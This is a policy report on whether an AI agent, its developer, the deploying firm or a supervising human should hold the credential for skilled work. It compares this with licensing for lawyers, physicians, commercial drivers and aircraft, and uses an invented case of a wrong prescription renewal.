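# Who should hold the licence when AI agents do skilled work: the agent, the firm that deploys it, or the human who supervises it

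## What a credential does and which parties it could bind

A credential is an official or private attestation that its holder may do something, is fit to do it, or is who it claims to be. Governments and professions require credentials for work in which mistakes can kill or ruin people, such as that of physicians, lawyers, truck drivers and pilots. Most of these systems developed around people, who study, sit examinations, can be identified by name and can lose their livelihood. AI agents, systems that use an AI model to take actions towards a goal, such as filing a form or renewing a prescription, now do parts of the same work. Utah has a law that lets AI prescribe some drugs, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) described a bill then before the US Congress that would let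 AI systems prescribe without human sign-off. The credential for such work could go to the agent, the company that built it, the firm that deploys it or the human who supervises it, and who should hold it is in dispute.

### The parties

Lawyers and engineers use the word "agent" differently. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses "AI agent" for systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with limited human involvement. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add two features that distinguish agents from earlier software. An agent acts on the outside world, for example by using a flight-booking website, whereas a chatbot interacts only with its user. An agent can also follow instructions that leave much unspecified.

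In the common law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of US agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, which cannot be an agent in this sense. Kolt notes that the Restatement qualifies this position with the words "at present", and that some scholars have argued for a different rule. AI agents are not currently legal entities, as Chan and colleagues note. An AI agent therefore cannot own money or owe a duty in its own right, however skilled it is.

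It is also not obvious where one agent ends and another begins. The same model can run with different instructions, tools, data access and surroundings, and a client deals with the whole configured system. Two clinics that buy the same product can therefore end up with agents of quite different quality. Chan and colleagues similarly distinguish agent "instances", each with its own user, memory and tools, and observe that two instances of one model may behave differently and so may justify different treatment.

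The developer is the company that builds the model or the agent. The deploying firm is the company or institution that uses an agent to serve clients, patients or the public. The EU's AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, while a "deployer" uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. One organisation can be both, as when a hospital builds its own agent. There can also be several developers. Penn LDI notes that one company may create the underlying model while another trains it further for medical use and others supply plug-ins, and nobody is clearly accountable for the result.

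The supervising human is the named person who reviews an agent's work or can overrule or stop it. The closest thing to a legal definition is again in EU law. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but it does not require those people to hold a licence. The duty is not yet fully in force. An amending regulation deferred it to 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes employment, education and credit assessment, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

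The client is the person who receives the work, such as a patient, a litigant or a passenger. Clients hold no credential in any of these schemes, but the credential exists to protect them.

### Four instruments

*Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), by the economist Milton Friedman, gives the classic account of three of the instruments and ranks them by how far each restricts the freedom to work. Registration requires people who do a certain kind of work to put their names on an official list, and the state turns nobody away. Under certification, an examiner vouches for the holder's skill, but people without the certificate may still do the work. Licensing forbids the work to everyone who has not satisfied the authority. Friedman wanted to abolish licensing, even for physicians, because he expected any such scheme to become a tool with which a trade keeps out competitors. He thought certification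 could do nearly everything that people wanted from licensing. US state governments still use definitions very close to his.

The fourth instrument, the identity credential, is newer in this setting. It proves who the holder is, or who stands behind it.

| Instrument | What the issuer checks | Compulsory for the work? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Competence | Yes | A physician's licence |
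| Certification | Competence or another standard | No, though it may reserve a title | Certified public accountant |
| Registration | Little beyond name, address and type of service | Yes | A taxi driver's number |
| Identity credential | Who the holder is, or on whose behalf it acts | Only where the other party demands it | A signed file that ties an AI agent to a verified person |

A credential's official name is an unreliable guide to whether it is a licence or a certification. The practical test is whether someone may lawfully do the job without it. The National Governors Association's *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022) gives the example of the "certified nurse aide", who cannot work in US nursing homes without the certificate and so in substance holds a licence. Many states also call their licensing process for ambulance workers certification, according to the National Registry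 of EMTs' *Legal Differences Between Certification and Licensure*.

That test also applies to proposals about AI, such as the "autonomy certificates" in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). Under this scheme, a developer gives a working agent to an outside body, along with a written case for how independently the agent can operate. The outside body runs its own tests and, if the agent passes, issues the developer a certificate. The developer must repeat the process when the agent or its surroundings change. As described, this is certification, but the same certificate would become a licence if a legislature made it a crime to run an agent without one.

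*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes an identity credential designed for AI agents in China. A person registers an agent's public key, a string of data that others can use to check the agent's digital signature. The agent then carries a credential showing that a verified person stands behind it, but not the person's name. The police ministry can match a reference number to the person, and a second body can match the same number to the agent, so tracing an agent to its owner requires both sets of records. The scheme is voluntary under present Chinese law. In the United States, a draft from the national standards institute NIST, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), sought public comment on how to tie an agent's identity to a human's and how to issue and revoke its keys. The draft drew more than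 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

None of this shows whether the agent is competent. Chan and colleagues compare linking agents to people with putting a licence plate on a car. The comparison holds here too, since a plate can be used to trace the car's owner but isn't evidence that the driver is competent.

### Five jobs, and who can do them

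A credential can do up to five jobs. It can screen out the incompetent. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards (2013), US medical boards evaluate a candidate's education, training, examination results and character before admitting them. A credential can also limit the work to a scope of practice, which is the list of tasks, clients and conditions that a licence covers. Doing reserved work without a licence is unauthorised practice, which can bring a fine or a jail sentence. A credential can identify who acted. Friedman's taxi number does only this, so a passenger who has been robbed needs to remember only the number to identify the driver. A credential can attach duties, such as keeping records or reporting accidents. Finally, it lets the authority that granted permission restrict it or take it back.

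Proposals for AI cover only some of these jobs. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a US think tank, is most detailed on scope, with three classes of licence for clinical AI services and four levels of autonomy within them. Identity schemes mainly address the third job and at most provide a basis for the fourth and fifth.

The parties differ in which parts of a credential could apply to them. A physician can sit an examination and lose her career, but she has no control over software that a company updates overnight in a thousand clinics. A clinic cannot sit an examination, but inspectors can review its procedures, and it has money, insurance and a fixed address. Only the developer can change the product everywhere, though it may never see the patient's file. An agent can take the same test every week, and an operator can switch it off faster than a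 disciplinary hearing could be scheduled. Enforcing duties against an agent may be harder, since Kolt finds it unclear how fines or social disapproval could apply to one at all.

Existing regulation also relies on more than one party. The Professional Standards Authority's *Right-touch regulation* (2025), guidance from the body that oversees Britain's health-profession regulators, describes three lines of defence against harm: the professionalism of front-line staff, the controls inside their organisation, and outside bodies such as regulators. The first line is supposed to catch the most harm, and an agent that renews prescriptions takes over work from those front-line staff.

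### One wrong prescription, four possible holders

In this invented case, a clinic uses an AI agent to handle repeat prescriptions. One patient has taken lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, for years. In March a hospital specialist tells her to stop because a blood test has shown a dangerously high level of potassium, which the drug can raise further. The specialist's letter reaches the clinic as a scanned image. The agent reads the clinic's medication list, which still includes lisinopril, but the clinic never gave it access to scanned letters. In April the pharmacy sends an automatic request for a renewal. The agent renews the prescription and adds it to a list of about 140 renewals that the supervising physician can overrule that afternoon, but she overrules none. The patient assumes that her doctors have changed their minds, takes the tablets, and ends up in hospital with a disturbed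 heartbeat.

Suppose first that only the physician holds a credential. The medical board then has an identifiable person it can fine, retrain or suspend. It would have to decide whether a competent physician should have caught one bad renewal among 140, which her examinations didn't test. If it suspends her, the clinic can replace her with a colleague the next morning, and the agent will keep missing scanned letters.

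A regulator that had licensed the clinic could check which records the agent reads, how many renewals each physician has to review, and who keeps the medication list up to date. It could halt the renewals until the clinic gave the agent access to the letters, which would fix the fault in this case. Halting renewals would help less if the model had opened the letter and misread it. The clinic might then be unable to find out why, and an order against one clinic would not protect patients at the developer's other customers.

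If the developer held the credential, the regulator could protect all of those patients at once by requiring a version that refuses to renew any drug while the file contains unread documents, or by taking the product off the market. The developer might well reply that its instructions told clinics to connect all correspondence. A general suspension would also stop sound renewals at the clinics that had followed those instructions.

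If the agent itself held the licence, the regulator could suspend it and the renewals would stop. But someone would have to decide whether the suspension covered only this clinic's configured system or every system that runs on the same model. The patient could not collect compensation from the agent, which would have no income or reputation to lose. Bressman and colleagues address this by leaving legal liability with people and companies. In their scheme, which Penn LDI sets out in a table, a digital licensing board could put an AI system on probation, require changes or revoke its licence. The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable under restricted licences and for riskier functions, and developers would become liable as the system's autonomy grew.

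The agent would not necessarily hold the licence. CHLPI's *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead* reports that, under the same proposal, the developer would receive the licence for the base model. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a related but narrower plan in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that a specific model would be licensed for a defined scope in a particular setting, such as one rural health centre. "Licensing the AI" can therefore mean issuing quite different licences to different holders.

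### Four views and where they part

Those who would license the supervising human see the agent as a tool whose work a qualified professional must answer for. Those who would license the deploying firm want the institution that chooses, sets up and monitors the agent to hold both the permission and the responsibility. A third group would license the agent itself, after tests and a trial period, for a stated scope of practice. A fourth would only keep a register of which agent acted and for whom, without judging the agent's competence.

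Proposals for who should hold the licence differ first on what tests can verify. Bergman and his co-authors would require a medical AI to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and then to treat a set number of patients while clinicians review its cases. If such results predict how an agent will handle untidy records and unusual patients, a regulator can judge the agent directly. Otherwise the regulator has to judge the people and firms around the agent.

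They also disagree about whether supervision works. One of Nebraska's criteria for licensing an occupation, quoted by the National Governors Association, is that practitioners work very independently and cannot be closely supervised. By that criterion, an agent under effective supervision would need no licence of its own. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, doubt that current supervision is effective, because extended use of AI wears down the mental capacities that oversight needs. They call for tools and working practices that support the overseer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the AI Act's oversight rules assume a person can follow what an agent is doing in real time and can halt or reverse it, which may not be feasible with AI agents.

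The remaining disagreement is about who is sanctioned. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, argues that the law lacks some of its usual preconditions when agents act, including ways to identify who is responsible and to trace what caused the harm. A register might help identify who is responsible, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to strike off the physician, fine the clinic, withdraw the developer's product or switch off the agent. In the lisinopril case, each of those sanctions would leave different patients at risk.

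## How lawyers, doctors and commercial drivers are licensed

Lawyers, doctors and commercial drivers are all licensed as individuals. The rules for each profession differ in how much they also require of the employer, and in how much supervised work a newcomer must do before working alone. Both differences matter for AI agents, because clients will usually deal with an agent through a firm, and someone has to decide when the agent may work unsupervised.

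### Lawyers

The highest court in each US jurisdiction controls who may practise before its courts, according to the National Conference of Bar Examiners, a non-profit that writes bar examinations (NCBE, 2026). A typical candidate first earns a three-year law degree after college, then sits the bar examination and, in nearly every state, a separate multiple-choice test on professional ethics. Meanwhile, bar officials investigate her character, asking about convictions, unpaid debts, dismissals and cheating at university. Lying on the form can hurt her more than the offence itself would. Once the court has sworn her in, she may take almost any legal work in the state, from a divorce to a merger. Few states require supervised practice first.

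Clients, judges and other lawyers can report a lawyer to a disciplinary office, which investigates and brings charges. The court can reprimand, suspend or disbar her. Stealing clients' money is the classic reason for disbarment, while a lawyer who does poor work is more likely to face a malpractice suit.

States define unauthorised practice of law differently, but the ban generally covers advising a particular person on a legal problem, drafting documents that affect someone's rights, and appearing in court for another person. A stationer can sell blank will forms, but a shop assistant who tells a customer which clause to use may be breaking the law. Most states also forbid non-lawyers to own law firms. Arizona and Utah have relaxed that rule, which matters to companies that want to sell legal work done by AI.

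Lawyers still delegate much of their work to people without licences, such as paralegals and investigators. The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct that most states have adopted in some form, and Rule 5.3 covers this delegation. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* requires partners and other managers to make reasonable efforts to put firm-wide measures in place to keep non-lawyers' conduct within professional standards. A lawyer who directly supervises a non-lawyer has a similar duty for that person. Paragraph (c) of the ABA's *Rule 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance* (2022) makes a lawyer responsible for a non-lawyer's misconduct if she ordered or knowingly approved it. Partners and direct supervisors are also responsible if they learned of the misconduct in time to limit the harm and did nothing.

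If a paralegal forges a client's signature on a sworn statement, a supervising lawyer who knew nothing of it isn't responsible for the forgery under paragraph (c). She may still have breached her own duty if nobody trained the paralegal or checked his work. A lawyer who supervises software that drafts hundreds of documents a day will seldom know about a particular error in time, so her duty to set up and check the work would matter more than paragraph (c).

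In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority admits individual solicitors and separately authorises the firms in which most of them work. To be admitted, solicitors must pass a two-part national examination and complete two years of qualifying work experience. A firm must carry professional indemnity insurance and name someone responsible for compliance with the rules and someone responsible for its handling of money. The regulator can fine the firm, attach conditions to its authorisation or shut it down. Only a few US states, including New York and New Jersey, let the authorities discipline a law firm as a whole.

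English law also reserves much less work to lawyers. The Legal Services Act 2007 lists six reserved activities, including court advocacy, the conduct of litigation and some probate work, and anyone may charge for most other kinds of legal advice. A software company could therefore sell advice on an employment contract in London without a licence, though the same product might expose it to a charge of unauthorised practice in many US states.

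### How examiners build a licensing exam

A licensing exam starts from a study of the job. One example is the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination, which is replacing the older bar exam in most US jurisdictions. NCBE's *The NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026) describes a national survey of the tasks lawyers perform in their first three years after licensing, how often they perform them, and how critical each task is. Committees of experts then turned the results into a blueprint for the exam, covering eight areas of law, such as contracts and evidence, and seven skills, such as legal research and negotiation.

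No exam can cover the whole job, so the blueprint fixes how to sample it. Candidates spend nine hours, over a day and a half, on three kinds of question:

| Question type | Number | Share of score | What it samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate multiple-choice questions | 120 | 49% | Many points across all eight areas of law |
| Question sets built on one set of facts | 6 | 21% | Drafting, or advice to a client, in a given situation |
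| Performance tasks | 3 | 30% | Research, analysis and writing from a file of documents |

The multiple-choice questions cover many topics. They also let examiners compare one year's exam with the next, because each paper includes unscored trial questions that examiners use to measure difficulty before counting those questions in a later exam. The performance tasks look more like a lawyer's work, but each takes about an hour, so there is room for only three, and nearly a third of a candidate's score depends on them. Two graders independently mark each written answer, according to The Bar Examiner's *The Testing Column* (2026). This makes the score depend less on who grades it, but candidates can still be lucky or unlucky with the topics they get.

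The pass mark comes from human judgement. Schwartz (2025), who runs test measurement at NCBE, describes a three-day workshop in May 2025 at which 84 lawyers, judges, law teachers and bar officials recommended a pass mark. They first agreed on a description of a candidate who only just deserves a licence. For each multiple-choice question, they then estimated what percentage of such candidates would answer correctly. This is called the modified Angoff method. If the panel's average estimates for three questions were 80, 60 and 40 per cent, the pass mark for those questions would be 1.8 out of 3.

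For written work, panelists read real answers without seeing the grades and chose two that seemed just good enough to pass. If graders had given those answers a 3 and a 4, the threshold fell between those grades. On the last day, the panel also said which pass marks and failure rates it would find reasonable, to guard against a standard that was far too harsh or lenient.

NCBE's *Guidance Brief on the Recommended NextGen UBE Passing Score Range* (2025) puts the recommended passing range at 610 to 620 on the new scale, which corresponds to 260 to 270 on the old one. Each jurisdiction sets its own mark, so a candidate with 614 points would pass where the mark is 610 and fail where it is 616. The plan by Bergman and his co-authors to license medical AI uses the median human score as the mark, which avoids the question of what a barely competent candidate can do. That is simpler, but a comparison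 with other candidates doesn't establish that the score is high enough for the job.

According to Schwartz, a candidate who barely passes can spot the main issues, do basic research and write adequately, but may still need guidance with complex analysis, delicate communication and professional judgement. Her exam tested client counselling through short written answers and multiple-choice questions, without a client present. Most US states nonetheless let her practise alone straight away and rely on employers to provide the guidance.

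In July 2026, 2,640 people completed the first live NextGen bar exam, but a network failure at the Washington State venue prevented 647 registered candidates from doing so, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). In August, the ABA's policymaking body voted to urge more oversight of bar exams, according to Law360's *ABA Seeks Bar Exam Reform Following Tech Failures*. By 1 December, NCBE was contributing $50,000 to a fund to reimburse Washington candidates, according to Hill's *NCBE kicks in $50K to Washington bar examinee reimbursement fund* (2026). The old exam is still far more common. In July 2026, 44 jurisdictions used it and 44,472 people sat its multiple-choice part, according to The Bar Examiner (2026). Thirteen more jurisdictions are due to switch in July 2027, and NCBE expects 52 to have switched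 by July 2028.

### Physicians and the hospitals around them

Doctors must complete supervised practice to be licensed, which US lawyers mostly don't have to do. Medical students usually take Step 1 of the US Medical Licensing Examination, on the science behind medicine, about halfway through a four-year degree. They normally take Step 2, on diagnosis and treatment, before they graduate. Step 3 is a two-day test that includes simulated cases on a computer, and most candidates take it during residency, the paid hospital training that follows the degree.

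The examination's managers raised the Step 2 pass mark from 214 to 218 in July 2025. They made a larger change in 2020, when they suspended the only part in which candidates interviewed and examined actors playing patients. They never brought it back. Candidates can now pass all three steps without speaking to a patient, so medical schools and residency programmes have to judge how they behave with one. Passing all three steps does not by itself give a candidate the right to practise.

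Residency lasts three years in family medicine and about seven in neurosurgery. The supervising physician at first stands beside the resident, then stays within reach, and eventually reviews the work afterwards. Residents earn this independence separately for each task. A resident allowed to work alone when inserting a drip into a large vein may still need a surgeon beside her when removing an appendix.

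State medical boards grant a full licence after one to three years of residency, depending on the state and on where the candidate studied. Several states now offer provisional licences to experienced foreign-trained physicians without requiring them to repeat residency. Texas passed such a law in 2025, which requires applicants to have a job offer from a health-care provider in the state.

A full medical licence covers all of medicine. A dermatologist who performed heart surgery in her own clinic would not commit unauthorised practice, though the licensing board might well revoke her licence for incompetence. Other institutions limit what physicians do in practice. Private bodies certify that a physician has trained in a specialty and passed its examinations. This board certification is legally voluntary, but many hospitals and insurers require it.

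Hospitals impose the tighter limit. A physician needs privileges, which are one hospital's permission to treat patients there, and the hospital grants them for named procedures or groups of procedures. A committee of physicians checks her training, references, recent cases and any entries in the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions. The hospital's governing body then decides, and colleagues usually watch her early cases closely. The hospital reviews her privileges every two or three years. It can withdraw permission for one operation and leave the rest in place. If it restricts her privileges for more than 30 days because of her competence or conduct, it must report the restriction to the Data Bank, where the next hospital she applies to will see it.

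Hospital privileges are the closest existing parallel to Bergman's proposal to license a specific AI model for a defined scope in one setting. They work because the hospital sees a physician's results and can compare them with her colleagues'. A small clinic with one AI agent would have fewer cases and nothing to compare its results with.

Courts have held hospitals to this role. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a doctor put a college football player's broken leg in a cast that cut off the circulation, and surgeons later had to amputate. The hospital argued that the doctor alone was responsible for medical decisions. The Supreme Court of Illinois upheld the verdict against the hospital, holding that the jury could find the hospital itself negligent, either for having too few trained nurses to notice the failing circulation or for not requiring a second opinion.

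Nurse practitioners and physician assistants also diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, with shorter training than physicians. More than half of the states let nurse practitioners work without a physician's supervision, either immediately or after gaining some experience. Florida, for example, allows independent practice in primary care after 3,000 supervised hours. Other states require nurse practitioners to have a written agreement with a physician throughout their careers. Physician assistants more often need an ongoing relationship with a physician, who decides which tasks to delegate. Some states limit how many assistants one physician may supervise, or require the physician to review a share of their charts. No such limit applied to the physician in the lisinopril case, who had about 140 renewals to check in an afternoon.

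### The driver, the carrier and the truck

Trucking divides permission most clearly between the person, the company and the machine. Under a 1986 statute, the federal government sets minimum standards for testing drivers, and states issue the commercial driver's licence (CDL). The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, explains this arrangement in *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Drivers Licenses (CDL)* (2026).

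A new heavy-truck driver first sees a medical examiner on a federal list, who can certify her as fit for up to two years. She passes a written knowledge test to get a learner's permit, and takes a course at a school on a federal registry. After at least 14 days with the permit, she may take the skills test. In the test, she has to inspect the truck and explain what she is checking, manoeuvre it in a confined area and drive it on public roads.

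The vehicle a commercial driver uses for the test helps set the scope of her licence. If she takes the test in an automatic, she is not licensed to drive a commercial truck with a manual gearbox. She can take further tests for endorsements to drive tankers, double trailers or buses, or to carry hazardous materials. Neither law nor medicine ties a licence so closely to the equipment used in the test. A regulator that tested AI agents would face the same issue as one that tests drivers, because an agent may work well with one set of tools and badly with another.

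After passing the tests, a driver still faces limits on how she works. She may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour working day, and must then take 10 hours off. A state must disqualify her if she drives a commercial vehicle while drunk, leaves the scene of an accident or uses the vehicle to commit a felony. She usually loses her licence for a year after the first such offence, and can lose it for life after a second.

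The company that runs the trucks, called the carrier, needs its own permission. A carrier that hauls other people's goods across state lines must register, file proof of insurance and obtain federal operating authority. FMCSA normally audits a new carrier within about a year. After a fuller review, it can rate the carrier satisfactory, conditional or unsatisfactory. A carrier rated unsatisfactory must stop operating unless it fixes the faults within 45 or 60 days, depending on what it carries. But most carriers have never been rated, so the absence of a bad rating is weak evidence of safety.

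The truck is checked separately. Its manufacturer certifies that the design meets federal safety standards. The carrier must have it inspected at least once a year, and the driver must make sure before each trip that it is safe. Roadside officers can order a truck with bad brakes off the road while its driver keeps her licence, or stop a driver who has exceeded her permitted hours and let a colleague drive the truck on.

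Since 2025 the federal government has tightened control over who gets a commercial driver's licence (CDL). A rule in force since 16 March 2026 restricts CDLs for drivers domiciled abroad to holders of three kinds of work or investor visa. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration argues mainly that states cannot check foreign driving records, whereas consular officials vet these visa holders. It also identified 17 fatal crashes in 2025 that killed 30 people and were caused by drivers the rule would exclude, and none caused by drivers who would stay eligible. Crash counts alone cannot show that the excluded drivers were more dangerous, because they don't account for how many drivers were in each group or how far they drove.

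A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., blocked an interim version of the rule in November 2025 but refused on 5 May 2026 to pause the final version, according to Overdrive's *FMCSA's non-domiciled CDL ban scores major victory in clash with non-citizen drivers*. Rose (2026), in *Trump administration's crackdown on immigrant truckers rolls into appeals court*, reported that the court heard arguments on 15 September and that critics doubted the restrictions would do much for road safety. The judges asked whether the government had relied too heavily on immigration status instead of making a reasoned safety case, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Feds On Immigrant Truck Driver Restrictions*. Rahman (2026), in *Trump admin dealt legal blow over immigrant truckers*, reported that in mid-November the rule was still in force and the court had not decided the challenge.

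A related case concerned the states that issue the licences. FMCSA had found error rates of about 25 per cent in California's files on these drivers, 49 per cent in Texas's and 53 per cent in New York's. It decided to withhold $73.5 million in highway money from New York. In a sample of 200 New York licences and permits, 101 expired later than the drivers' immigration documents, according to Rahman. On 13 November 2026, a second appeals court ruled for New York because the rules at the time did not require the expiry dates to match. Much of New York's supposed error rate therefore seems to come from applying a requirement that did not yet exist.

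On 31 August 2026 FMCSA also announced the removal of more than 110 driving schools from its registry, proposed to remove over 160 more and began an audit of the outside examiners who give skills tests (Lockridge, 2026, *FMCSA Removes 110 Truck Driver Training Schools from Certified ELDT List*). Schools had been able to certify themselves. *CDL training organizations welcome tighter FMCSA oversight* (Abbott, 2026) describes moves to make them document their courses, instructors, equipment and premises. A well-designed test gives little protection if the school or the examiner is dishonest, and the same would apply to any private laboratory that tested AI agents for a fee.

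Federal rules have long required commercial drivers to know enough English for the job. In August 2026, FMCSA proposed putting its policy for enforcing that requirement into regulation, so that a later administration could not undo it by withdrawing a memo, according to *FMCSA Moves to Codify English Language Requirements for Commercial Drivers* (Lockridge, 2026).

### The firm behind a personal licence

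In all three fields, licensed individuals usually work within an organisation that has its own duties. Federal trucking rules are the most explicit about this. A carrier must make sure its drivers meet every duty the rules place on them, and it may not knowingly let someone drive on a suspended licence. Hospitals choose their physicians, limit what they may do and review their work. Most US states do not license law firms, but Rule 5.3 requires partners to control how their firm uses unlicensed staff.

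Even with these duties, the personal licence is still needed, because some licensed people have no separate firm to check them. A lawyer in sole practice has no partners, and a trucker who drives her only truck under her own operating authority is both driver and carrier. A larger firm would still have its duties if an AI agent took over the licensed person's work, but regulators would have to decide what a carrier should check in place of a driver's licence, or a hospital in place of a surgeon's training.

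| Credential | Who is bound | What is tested | Scope | Renewal | Grounds for removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US law licence | The lawyer, who may also answer for non-lawyers' work | Legal knowledge, written skills, ethics, character | Almost all legal work in one state | Usually every year or two, with further education in most states | Dishonesty, crime, serious neglect of clients |
| English law firm's authorisation | The firm and its managers | Management, insurance, compliance arrangements | The reserved activities it is authorised to carry on | Continuing, with yearly fees and insurance | Serious breaches of the rules, risk to clients or their money |
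| US medical licence | The physician | Medical knowledge, supervised training, character | All of medicine in one state | Every one to three years | Incompetence, misconduct, addiction that affects work, crime |
| Hospital privileges | The physician; the hospital answers for its choice | Training, references, recent cases | Named procedures at one hospital | Every two or three years | Poor results, misconduct, loss of the state licence |
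| Commercial driver's licence | The driver | Health, knowledge, vehicle inspection, driving | Vehicle class, endorsements and restrictions | Up to eight years; medical certificate up to two | Drunk driving, leaving an accident, felony with the truck, repeated serious violations |
| Carrier's operating authority | The company | Insurance and, after entry, safety records | Type of transport across state lines | Continuing, with insurance and an update every two years | Lapsed insurance, uncorrected unsatisfactory rating, immediate danger |

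## How aircraft are certified, and what is left to airlines and pilots

An aircraft maker has to convince a regulator that its design is safe before any airline can carry passengers in the aircraft, whereas US truck makers certify their own designs. This makes aviation the closest existing model for licensing an AI agent or its developer. But design approval is only the first of five approvals that an ordinary airline flight requires. The others cover the factory, the individual aircraft, the airline and the pilot.

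### Five approvals for one flight

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, first issues a type certificate, which approves a design and covers every aircraft built to it. The manufacturer earns it through several years of analysis, ground tests and flight tests. The certificate does not expire, and its holder is responsible for the design for as long as aircraft of that type fly. The holder must report dangerous failures to the FAA and tell owners how to maintain the aircraft. If the design turns out to be unsafe, the FAA can order every owner to inspect the aircraft, modify it or stop flying it, and the holder must develop the repair.

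A production certificate lets a factory build the approved design in quantity. Its holder is responsible for the factory's quality controls and for making sure each finished aircraft matches the design. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 in flight. The design called for four bolts to hold the panel in place, but workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel for a repair and closed it without replacing the bolts. The FAA briefly grounded similar aircraft for inspection and then capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month.

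Each aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The certificate stays valid only while the owner or operator maintains the aircraft as the rules require.

To get an operating certificate, an airline has to satisfy the FAA about its managers, manuals, maintenance and training. The FAA also specifies which aircraft the airline may use, where it may fly them and the minimum visibility for landing. The airline is responsible for ensuring that its crews are trained and rested, and for deciding whether a flight should leave. Large US airlines must also employ licensed dispatchers, who plan each flight with the captain and share responsibility for the plan.

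The captain needs an airline transport pilot's licence, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying, and a recent medical certificate. She also needs a type rating, a qualification to fly one model of large aircraft or a family of similar ones. She earns it through a course and a test, usually in a simulator, and the airline checks her flying regularly afterwards. In flight she has the final say, and in an emergency she may break any rule as far as the emergency requires. She does not have to judge whether the design is safe, and relies for that on the type certificate and a manual that originates with the manufacturer.

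### Where one in a billion comes from

To assess a design, engineers list the ways its systems could fail and grade each failure by its effects. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for airliner manufacturers, sets out five grades. The more serious the failure, the rarer it has to be. The last column of the table gives the matching level in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software.

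| Grade of failure | Typical effect | Acceptable average rate per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000, with no calculation required | D |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B |
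| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion | A |

The figure for catastrophic failures dates from Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that all of Concorde's catastrophic system failures together should occur less than once in ten million hours. That total was impractical to check, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and allotted each an equal share of the total, one in a billion hours. The standard therefore rests on a rough estimate and a convenient round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

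No manufacturer could fly long enough to observe such a rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. Suppose an aircraft is lost only if two sensors both fail, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent and the crew would notice either one, the chance of losing both in the same one-hour flight is about one in ten billion, which is well within the limit. Now suppose one sensor can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it only every 1,000 hours. On average it will be broken 0.5 per cent of the time, and the chance of losing both rises to about one in 20 million, which is fifty times the limit.

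This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If the manufacturer cannot show that they are, the FAA treats them as a single failure, and with narrow exceptions no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. A clinic that used two copies of the same AI model to check each other would struggle to meet this rule, since both could misread a letter in the same way.

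Engineers do not calculate a failure rate for pilots, because the FAA considers that infeasible. If the crew would recognise a warning and could respond without excessive workload, the safety analysis may assume that they will respond correctly.

### Approving software by how it was made

Failure rates suit parts that break or wear out, but a software mistake is present from the first flight and causes trouble whenever certain conditions arise. Testers can check a simple system exhaustively, but a complex one has too many possible states to test them all. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts evidence that the developer worked in a way likely to find and correct mistakes. DO-178C, which the industry standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets out what that evidence should be for software.

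The software's level depends on the worst effect its failure could have. Level A has 71 objectives, Level D has 26 and Level E has none. An auditor should be able to trace any requirement to the code that carries it out and the test that checks it, and trace any piece of code back to the requirement that explains why it is there. For many Level A objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking. FAA staff, or company engineers acting on the FAA's behalf, audit samples of this work at several points in the project.

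Testing is still a large part of the work, and the standard sets how much of the program the tests must cover. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the code. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. For example, if an aircraft's brakes engage automatically only when the wheels are on the ground and the throttle is at idle, one pair of tests must differ only in whether the wheels are on the ground, and another only in whether the throttle is at idle.

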